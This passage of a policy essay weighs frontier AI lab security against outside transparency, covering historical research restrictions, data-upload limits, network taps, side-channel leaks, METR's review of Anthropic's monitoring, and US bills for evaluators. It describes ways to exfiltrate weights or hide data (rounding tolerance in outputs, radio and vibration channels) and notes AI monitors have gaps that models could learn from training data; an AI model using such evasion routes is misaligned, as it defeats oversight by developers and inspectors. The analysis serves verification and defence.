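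If the model is roughly right, Anthropic lost a few days in the race to superintelligence but could fall six weeks behind in competing for customers. A competitor that wins those customers could use the revenue to buy chips, so the commercial loss might eventually affect research too. The delay may also have set Anthropic back less than it seems. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages of training anyway.

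### Dangerous pathogens after 2001

After someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001, Congress tightened the rules for research on dangerous pathogens. Laboratories had to register, secure and account for their stocks, and staff with access needed government background checks. These rules resemble SL5 more than most research restrictions do, because they combine protected sites with vetted people.

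Dias and colleagues (2010), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, compared papers on anthrax and Ebola published before and after the new laws, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the laws didn't cover, as a control. The number of papers and researchers grew after 2002. Research didn't concentrate in a few large institutions, though some people had expected it to. American collaboration with foreign scientists increased for Ebola but decreased for anthrax work that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria.

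Research became less efficient under tighter security. Papers per million dollars of American research funding fell from about 17 to 3 for anthrax and from about 14 to 6 for Ebola. Researchers also left the field at a higher rate, but this didn't happen with the control.

The rules probably didn't cause all of the lost efficiency. Spending on biodefense at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) rose from about $50 million in 2001 to around $1.5 billion in 2003, and some of it paid for new buildings and scientists new to the subject. A field whose funding grows that fast would probably produce fewer papers per dollar under any rules. But the same money is part of the reason the work stayed in the US. AI companies also have a lot of money, which suggests that they could afford expensive security without moving, at least while investors keep funding them.

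### The pause on gain-of-function research

In October 2014, the US government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and NIH later made exceptions for 10 of them. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a review process for such work.

The pause stopped some researchers' work. It also affected Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam, which had made a bird flu virus spread between ferrets, because the laboratory relied on American grants. A government can restrict foreign researchers if they need something it controls. But the pause did not restrict anyone with other funding.

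The American grant that supported coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China began in mid-2014, before the pause, so the timing doesn't fit well with some critics' claim that the pause pushed this research there. In 2016, NIH asked whether the pause covered some of the planned work. The grant's recipient argued that it didn't, and NIH let the work continue on condition that the researchers stop if a modified virus grew much better than the original. The Wuhan institute did some of its coronavirus work at a lower level of containment than American laboratories generally used. The case shows that similar research can proceed elsewhere with less protection, but it doesn't show that the pause moved the research there.

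Some of the American work became less visible after the pause. In February 2019, the journal *Science* revealed that the government had approved two bird flu projects under the new process without announcing it. Officials kept the reviews confidential, so outside scientists couldn't judge the reasons for approval. This case is weaker evidence than anthrax and Ebola, because there were few projects and counting them can't show what researchers elsewhere would have done without the pause.

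### Encryption export controls

For much of the 1990s, the US treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. American companies usually had to limit software for foreign customers to 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In August 1995, a French researcher broke a message protected by the export version of Netscape's browser in about eight days, using roughly 120 workstations.

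Foreign companies supplied encryption that American companies couldn't. In 1999, Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made outside the US, in 35 countries, up from 656 at the end of 1997. At least 167 of them used strong encryption. The count can't show how many foreign products would have existed without the controls, since demand for encryption was growing everywhere, but it shows that foreign developers had no trouble making them.

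American companies also moved some of the work abroad. RSA Data Security, a leading encryption company, opened an Australian subsidiary in 1999 and hired local programmers to write strong encryption for the world market. The controls didn't apply to printed books, so in 1997 supporters of PGP, a program for encrypting email, took thousands of printed pages of its source code to Europe and scanned them. The US government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000.

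American export controls on encryption are the clearest case of work moving abroad, but it didn't go to less careful developers. Much foreign encryption was as good as its American counterpart and safer than the weakened versions American companies could export. The work didn't become secret either, because sellers wanted customers and many cryptographers published their code.

### Wartime patent secrecy

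During the Second World War, the US Patent Office placed secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications. An order stopped the office from examining the application and barred the inventor from describing the invention publicly or filing for a patent abroad. Officials used the orders most heavily for radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and canceled nearly all of them when the war ended.

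The economist Daniel Gross compared patenting in technical fields that received many secrecy orders with patenting in other fields. He found that the orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, but they also made it harder to sell the inventions they covered and slowed later inventions that built on them. Companies shifted their patenting away from the affected fields, and this lasted until at least 1960, long after the orders had ended.

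As far as patents can show, work thus moved between subjects rather than countries. The law barred inventors from filing abroad, and few could have moved during the war anyway. Some companies may have kept working in the restricted fields without applying for patents, so part of the apparent shift may have been a move into private secrecy. An AI developer could similarly direct its staff toward models or methods that the security rules don't cover.

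| Case | Stopped? | Slowed? | Moved? | Went secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen rules | No | Cost per paper rose; total output grew | Little sign of it | No clear sign |
| Gain-of-function pause | Yes, for some projects | Yes | No clear evidence | Partly, through confidential reviews after 2017 |
| Encryption controls | No | American exports, yes | Yes, to foreign companies and subsidiaries | No |
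| Patent secrecy | No | Follow-on invention, yes | To other technical fields | Yes, by design |

Encryption work moved most easily, and it needed only programmers and ordinary computers. Pathogen research needed special laboratories and largely stayed where it was, although generous funding was also a reason to stay. AI development needs even larger sites, so it would probably be harder to move than encryption work was.

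### Chip export controls as a current test

The US export controls on AI chips for China are a test of a related worry, that a country that can't buy a technology may learn to make its own. China has tried to do so, and in August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, which surprised many people who thought the controls would prevent it.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret Chinese project had built a prototype of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of these machines, and the US had pressed the Netherlands to block their sale to China. Former ASML engineers worked on the prototype, and one recruit received an identity card with a false name. The prototype generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The government aimed to produce them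 by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The controls gave China a stronger reason to hide this project, since publicity could have led to new restrictions. But China had been spending heavily on its own chip industry since at least 2014, so it would have tried to build such machines eventually. A projection that Anthropic cites puts Huawei's output of computing power at only a few percent of Nvidia's more than four years after the controls began. The controls have therefore encouraged China to build its own capacity, but that capacity is too small to replace what China lost.

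Chinese companies have also taken their work to chips in other countries. The Wall Street Journal reported that engineers from one company flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives. They planned to train a model in a local datacenter on about 300 rented servers and bring the results home.

Chip controls, unlike security rules, mainly burden the developers who might take over the work, so they make it harder for the work to move, as long as the controls work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to slow AI development in democratic countries while keeping the chip controls, and insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei backs three bills to restrain China and thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

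### Why frontier AI is harder to move

A developer that wanted to escape strict security would need another place with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips and enough electricity to run them. A one-gigawatt site costs nearly $40 billion, so moving an existing one would usually cost more than protecting it. If security added 10% to that price, the company would pay about $4 billion to stay. If it moved, its chips would lose value quickly while the replacement site was being built, and it would need American permission to export them to many destinations.

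But companies keep building new sites and can choose where to put each one, so over several years more of the work could end up abroad even if no existing chips are moved. IAPS expects many new datacenters to be built outside the West because of energy shortages and slow permits, and warns that they will be especially vulnerable there. Security costs would be another reason to build abroad, though probably a weaker one than electricity. Governments could reduce the effect by requiring the same protection wherever a company uses American chips.

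In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that a US ban on new datacenters could also lead companies to build in the United Arab Emirates or China, or to spend the money on better algorithms. They want an international ban on superintelligence, so they are not defending the companies' freedom to build. A security rule is much milder than a construction ban and gives companies less reason to leave. Their point about algorithms still matters, because a company can change its research plan more easily than it can relocate a datacenter.

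Better algorithms also make AI less dependent on large sites. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate that training a model equal to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, once cost about $43,000 and now costs about $73. *Sovereign by necessity?* says that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could cost single-digit millions in 2026, and that a determined state can always build last year's model. The cost of training frontier models, however, has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Security therefore seems unlikely to move frontier development to less careful developers quickly, but older capabilities spread whether or not the leading developers are secure.

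People move more easily than datacenters. In 1950, the US government withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, because it suspected him of being a communist. Officials kept him from leaving for five years, then let him go to China, where he led its missile program. Vetting that excludes AI researchers by nationality could likewise send valuable knowledge to the countries it is supposed to guard against, and it would lose more researchers than vetting each person individually.

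Whether the work would end up with less careful developers depends on where it went. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2025 gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, and failed the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. The grades depend partly on what companies publish, and Chinese companies may do safety work they don't describe in English. But xAI and Meta received a D, so a careful developer could fall behind a much less careful one even if all the work stayed in the United States.

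## Ways to stop theft while outsiders can still see in

A company can guard its weights closely and still tell people how capable a model is and what it does inside the company. Training methods are harder to keep secret without reducing openness, because an outsider who wants to check whether a model is safe may need to know how the company trained it. Anyone planning for both security and openness has to decide how much to reveal about those methods.

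### Four ways to organize AI research

The AI Futures Project compares four arrangements for research under its proposed deal between the US and China. It wants any arrangement to let the two governments check each other's use of chips without relying on trust, protect model weights from theft by the most capable states, and let customers keep using frontier models. The group thinks direct use is perhaps the most important form of transparency, because people learn much less from test scores and summaries than from using the model itself.

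The group recommends **total research transparency**. Companies would train models and run experiments in research datacenters, and serve customers from separate inference datacenters that may run only approved models. In a research datacenter, the weights, some training data and a few other sensitive items would go into a database that no one could read, not even the company's own researchers. Code, prompts, the AI systems' written reasoning and nearly everything else would go into a second database, and anyone could request information from it.

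An upload limit of about one megabyte per second would restrict how much data could leave the research datacenter. People would bid for that capacity in a continuous auction, and any data a buyer took out would also go into a free public database. Members of the public could buy computing time in the same buildings and run experiments on partly trained models, as company researchers do.

Under **filtered transparency**, the researchers work inside a guarded boundary with the chips. American and Chinese auditors work there too and write reports that both governments can redact before approving them for release. Finished weights go to the inference datacenters. Researchers come and go, and the group expects methods to leak mostly through what the researchers remember.

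**Algorithmic security** closes those routes. Researchers and auditors stay on site and can't communicate with anyone outside. Even the auditors can't send out ordinary reports, since someone could hide encoded weights in the wording. The public could still use the finished models, but everyone outside would have to trust the auditors' judgment about how companies made them.

Under **a ban on large-scale AI research**, there would be no new training runs to observe. Inspectors would count chips and visit datacenters without needing to learn anyone's methods. In the group's scenario, governments impose such a ban for about six months in 2029, and MIRI's proposed halt is similar. A ban avoids most of the conflict between security and openness, but only while governments are willing to go without better models.

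The group guesses that nearly five times as much algorithmic progress would leak to hidden projects under total research transparency as from sealed sites. The group still prefers openness because it fears poor regulation more. If research were secret, a few officials would decide which models were too dangerous and which training methods to ban. The only experts with current information would work for the companies those officials were regulating. With open research, academics, competitors and judges could examine the same evidence and point out mistakes.

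Openness would also change what companies want to invent. Many researchers think current models are safer because they reason in text people can read. But each company has a reason to explore designs without readable reasoning, in case a competitor does so first. Companies would have much less reason to start if they could all see that nobody else was trying, and if they had to share any gains immediately.

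The group concedes that the plan has drawbacks. Hidden projects would learn more methods. The group thinks methods are so hard to protect from top states that it would rather stop companies from inventing many new ones. Companies might avoid embarrassing research, such as tests of how their models misbehave, if everyone could see the results. Leading companies and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose the plan.

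In an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, an evaluator at METR supports total research transparency but acknowledges its drawbacks for the US. The government would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up most of the value of their intellectual property, and the country would lose much of its lead over China. The evaluator expects governments to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors.

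The case for publishing methods is much stronger under a deal in which governments limit chips and slow research, because a leaked method is then worth less. A company that published its methods today would give them to competitors who could use them at full speed. It could still publish the test results and safety arguments that Kokotajlo wants released.

### How long a model takes to leak

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. Copying it out at 5 kilobits per second would take about three and a half years. At the AI Futures Project's limit of one megabyte per second, which is 1,600 times faster, it would take about 19 hours.

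| Outgoing rate | 70-gigabyte model | 2-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kilobits per second | 3.5 years | 101 years |
| 1 megabit per second, as in the SL5 example | 6.5 days | 6 months |
| 1 megabyte per second, the AI Futures Project's limit | 19 hours | 23 days |

The megabyte limit works reasonably well for a very large model if someone is watching for theft, but it can't protect a small one by itself. A thief could also finish sooner by compressing the weights, though this would reduce the model's quality somewhat.

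The auction slows theft, because a thief would have to outbid everyone else to use the whole connection. With only 1% of the capacity, stealing the small model would take 81 days, and stealing the large one would take more than six years. Outsiders could also search the public copy of all outgoing data for anything that looks like hidden weights. However, well-encoded weights may look like ordinary experimental data, so the datacenter would also need software that screens each transfer before it leaves. The database must also stay unreadable, because researchers can't easily encode weights they can't open.

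The limit also covers only the research datacenters. The inference datacenters hold copies of the same weights and send customers far more data. Protecting them depends on checking that everything leaving is a genuine answer from an approved model. Companies need a fast connection to move new weights between the two kinds of site, and a thief might attack that instead.

The 5-kilobit figure comes from MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), which deals with a different kind of leak, in which data bypasses the official connection, for example by radio. An inspector would need extremely expensive defenses to stop every such leak. The paper argues that a few kilobits per second are tolerable because that rate is too slow to move a large model or link two sites for ordinary large-scale training. However, a short training method could still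 leak out at that rate within seconds.

### Recording a fingerprint of all traffic

Outsiders can't use an upload limit to check what a datacenter is doing, but they might be able to use network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya describes how taps could work when the datacenter owner and the inspector don't trust each other.

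The owner first declares what the chips are doing. A tap on each cable leaving the building then computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data. The inspector receives only the fingerprints and their times, while the owner keeps the data. Later, the inspector picks some fingerprints and demands the data behind them. The owner sends that data to a secure facility, which checks it against the fingerprints and reruns the work to see whether it matches the declaration. The owner can't fake the data afterward, because fake data would have different fingerprints. The inspector never has to read customers' conversations or see the weights.

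Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge of a datacenter would cost less than 0.01% of the site's price. Taps on the much faster connections between the chips would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%, and would probably have to sample the traffic rather than record all of it. Stock exchanges already use similar hardware to timestamp trades precisely.

Each side might suspect the other of tampering with the tap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which neither side has to trust the other's processors. Splitters in the optical fiber send the owner a copy of everything that goes to the inspector, so the owner can confirm that only fingerprints are leaving. The device also overwrites parts of each data packet that could carry a secret message, using random numbers that both sides generate together. It then releases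 packets on a fixed schedule so that nobody can signal through their timing. Nobody has yet built and tested the whole device, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months.

### What the taps would miss

Taps can't reveal an undeclared datacenter, so inspectors would still have to count chips and search for hidden sites. Negotiators would also have to decide which kinds of work a treaty should allow.

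Even at a declared site, an owner could hide data in a model's answers. Small rounding differences can change the result when an inspector reruns a calculation, so the inspector has to accept slight mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an owner could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could then smuggle out 40 megabits per second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which every chip is serving customers and the owner controls all the answers. Software that makes a model's answers exactly repeatable could prevent most of this leakage, and DeepSeek has released some.

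Taps at the edge are least useful against a secret intelligence explosion. They make it hard to get the results of undeclared work out of the building, but they don't prevent the work. AI systems doing research could design and train their successors inside one datacenter, and the company's leaders would need only a brief message to learn that it had worked. Detecting this requires taps between the chips, or some other check on how much computing the site has done.

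The tapped cables must also be the only way data can leave. According to MIRI, researchers have used ordinary memory chips as radio transmitters to send 100,000 bits per second through a concrete wall. Others used vibrations to send 17 million bits per second through six centimeters of steel. Power lines and cooling water can also carry signals.

Physics limits all these channels in the same way. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the greatest rate *C* at which a channel can carry information:

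*C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)*

Here *B* is the range of available frequencies, *S* is the strength of the signal and *N* is the strength of the noise. Inspectors can weaken the signal with metal enclosures and filters, and raise the noise by jamming. To limit a channel one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second, they would have to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by far more than that, although a strong hidden transmitter would offset part of this reduction.

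Inspectors could also open a random sample of servers. If a fraction *p* of the servers contain hidden devices, and inspectors always recognize a device when they open a server, the probability of finding at least one by checking *n* servers is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Checking 60 servers gives about a 95% chance of finding a device if 5% of servers contain one, but less than a 1% chance if only one in 10,000 does.

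The MIRI analysis estimates that the materials for all this would cost less than 1% as much as the chips and equipment being monitored. That estimate is based on three weeks of research rather than a working installation, so it could easily be too low. The analysis is more persuasive when it argues that an owner who wants to keep a treaty must never be caught, whereas a thief can fail many times before succeeding.

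The SL5 draft uses shielding to keep out foreign eavesdroppers. In this arrangement, the same shielding also forces all of the owner's traffic past the inspector's tap. The draft also calls for X-raying components to find tampering, which a treaty inspector would also want to do. Much of SL5 could therefore support verification if owners agree to the taps. A developer that installs the shielding but refuses the taps will be harder to monitor than it is today.

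### Does security need secrecy?

In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Security experts still follow this principle. They distrust security by obscurity, which relies on attackers not knowing a system's design, because designs leak and secret ones get less testing. The US government chose its current encryption standard in 2000 after an open competition in which cryptographers from many countries tried to break 15 candidates. Three years later it approved the winner, whose design was public, for protecting top secret information.

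If the principle held fully for AI, developers could publish nearly everything except the weights. It does apply to many of their defenses. The SL5 draft is public, and a company should lose little by describing its locks, upload limits and approval rules if they are sound. Network taps almost require an open design, because both sides have to inspect them.

A bank can replace a stolen encryption key and make the old one useless, but a company can't do this with stolen AI weights, which keep working for whoever has them. The principle of making the design public and keeping only the key secret fails completely for training methods, because the design is what the thief wants.

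Publishing how a defense works is also a poor fit for systems that watch AI models for bad behavior. A published encryption method can withstand years of attack, but current monitors have known gaps that a user or a model could exploit after reading about them. Future models may learn about these gaps from their training data. A company can therefore have a good reason to withhold examples of what its monitors missed, even though outsiders need those examples to judge how safe the company is.

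### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. The public version omits some material, but METR read the internal version and published its assessment of the part about misalignment on October 20.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agree with the company that the risk was low as of July. They base this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and aren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

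After reading the withheld examples, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had sound security reasons for leaving the examples out, but readers of the public report would still have been too confident in the monitoring. METR corrected this without publishing the examples, which is a good result for outside review.

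The terms of the review were less reassuring, because METR worked only from the report and Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But readers can't tell when a company has vetoed a review, so the reviews they see may be more favorable than the full set.

Anthropic has since given METR more access. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, with company computers and office space. Anthropic also gave up any veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

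METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, shows what better access can produce. Anthropic shared extensive private data as well as the internal report. It could still redact non-public information, but METR could say whether it had and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. That is among the most useful things an outsider could learn about a possible secret intelligence explosion, and METR could report it without releasing any weights.

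### The limits of invited evaluators

Evaluators who depend on a company's permission face many of the restrictions that compartmentalization places on employees. The Planned Obsolescence essay draws on first-hand experience of helping to prepare METR's earlier report on several AI companies. METR had to explain in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant to misalignment, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. The essay includes a friend's comparison of this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

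For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss everything the companies had shared. When METR could talk to more people, those people raised many considerations that the small group had missed. In a separate exercise, one employee worked inside a company for three weeks and had to avoid revealing anything confidential in meetings with his own manager. Rules that protect secrets can therefore make an evaluation worse even if nobody intends to hide a problem.

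In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR shares a research center with some of those companies' staff, as METR discloses. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

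Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic announced the new terms. Those terms partly answer the objection about independence, since METR can now publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval. But Anthropic can still end the arrangement, which matters most if the evaluators find something alarming. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, though a bank can't remove its supervisors.

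Evaluators also create some risk of theft, because each one is another insider whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit. Six extra people add little risk at a company that already has thousands of employees, particularly if they don't need to copy weights. Kokotajlo's proposal to give 10,000 researchers access would add considerably more.

### Bills that would require outside evaluation

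Congress could require access by law. As of early December 2026, members had put forward three main bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in who would do the testing.

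The SAFE AI Act is the only one that would place government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before internal use as well as before release, so a company could no longer avoid scrutiny by keeping a model in-house. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would let it ban fully automated AI research. Two Democrats and a Republican sponsor the bill. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, adds that the bill would require incident reports, fine violators and let states pass stronger rules.

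In September, Senator Adam Schiff praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). His later MONITOR Act would require a company to get a license before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on independent organizations rather than government staff to test models. Unless the bill's other provisions cover internal use, the license requirement would not stop a company from using an unapproved model for research.

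The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organizations, and it sets no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original version from July, which called for independent audits and incident reports and was meant to replace differing state rules with a national standard. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place.

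The SAFE AI Act would do most to expose a hidden project inside a known company, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which may be too late if AI progresses quickly. Officials would learn what the evaluators found but could keep it secret from the public. Independent organizations might publish more, though they would probably have less access to weights and training methods. A law could give evaluators full access and also require them to publish a summary of each model's abilities and risks.

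The White House is moving faster than Congress. According to Hashim and colleagues, Trump's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Auditors may hesitate to criticize a company that chooses and pays them, so the value of the audits will depend largely on whether companies can dismiss auditors or edit their reports.

### A break-even test

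A security measure makes covert superintelligence less likely if

*T > C + R + D*

*T* is the risk that tighter security removes by keeping stolen weights and methods from hidden projects. *C* is the risk it adds by helping a developer conceal its own work. *R* is the risk that rivals who can no longer see the work start secret programs in response, or threaten sabotage and so lead projects to hide. *D* is the risk that tighter security adds by moving work to developers who are more likely to hide it.

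The following numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that, without further security, theft has a 10% chance of leading to a covert superintelligence project, with stolen weights accounting for 6 percentage points and stolen methods for 4.

A limit on outgoing data might remove 4 of the 6 points that come from stolen weights, but none of those that come from stolen methods. It hides little and interrupts only some kinds of work, so it might add only half a point each for concealment, rivalry and displacement. A fully sealed site, which researchers can't leave, might remove 5 of the 6 points for stolen weights and 3 points for stolen methods. It would also hide the work from nearly everyone and drive some researchers to other employers.

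| Measure | *T* | *C* | *R* | *D* | Net change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on outgoing data | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 points lower |
| Fully sealed site | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 point higher |
| Sealed site with outside inspectors | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 points lower |

Limiting outgoing data does more good than harm even if the estimated 10% chance of a theft-fed project is far too high. If the limit's benefit shrinks in proportion to that chance, it would break even at just under 4%. Sealing the site does slightly more harm than good at 10% and would break even at 11.25%. Uncertainty about the risk of theft therefore makes the conclusion about sealing a site much less certain than the one about limiting its outgoing data.

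Adding inspectors improves the sealed site's result because they reduce concealment and reassure rivals. Its score for protection against theft drops by half a point, since inspectors are insiders too. The sealed site then does as well as the data limit but costs much more. On these numbers, a company that already limits outgoing data would gain nothing by also sealing the site, because sealing it would remove another 3.5 points of risk and add the same amount.

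Faster algorithmic progress would strengthen the case for the sealed site. If AI systems took over most research and doubled the risk from stolen methods to 8 points, the sealed site would remove 11 points of risk and add 9, so it would pass even without inspectors. The data limit would still remove only 4, since it doesn't protect methods.
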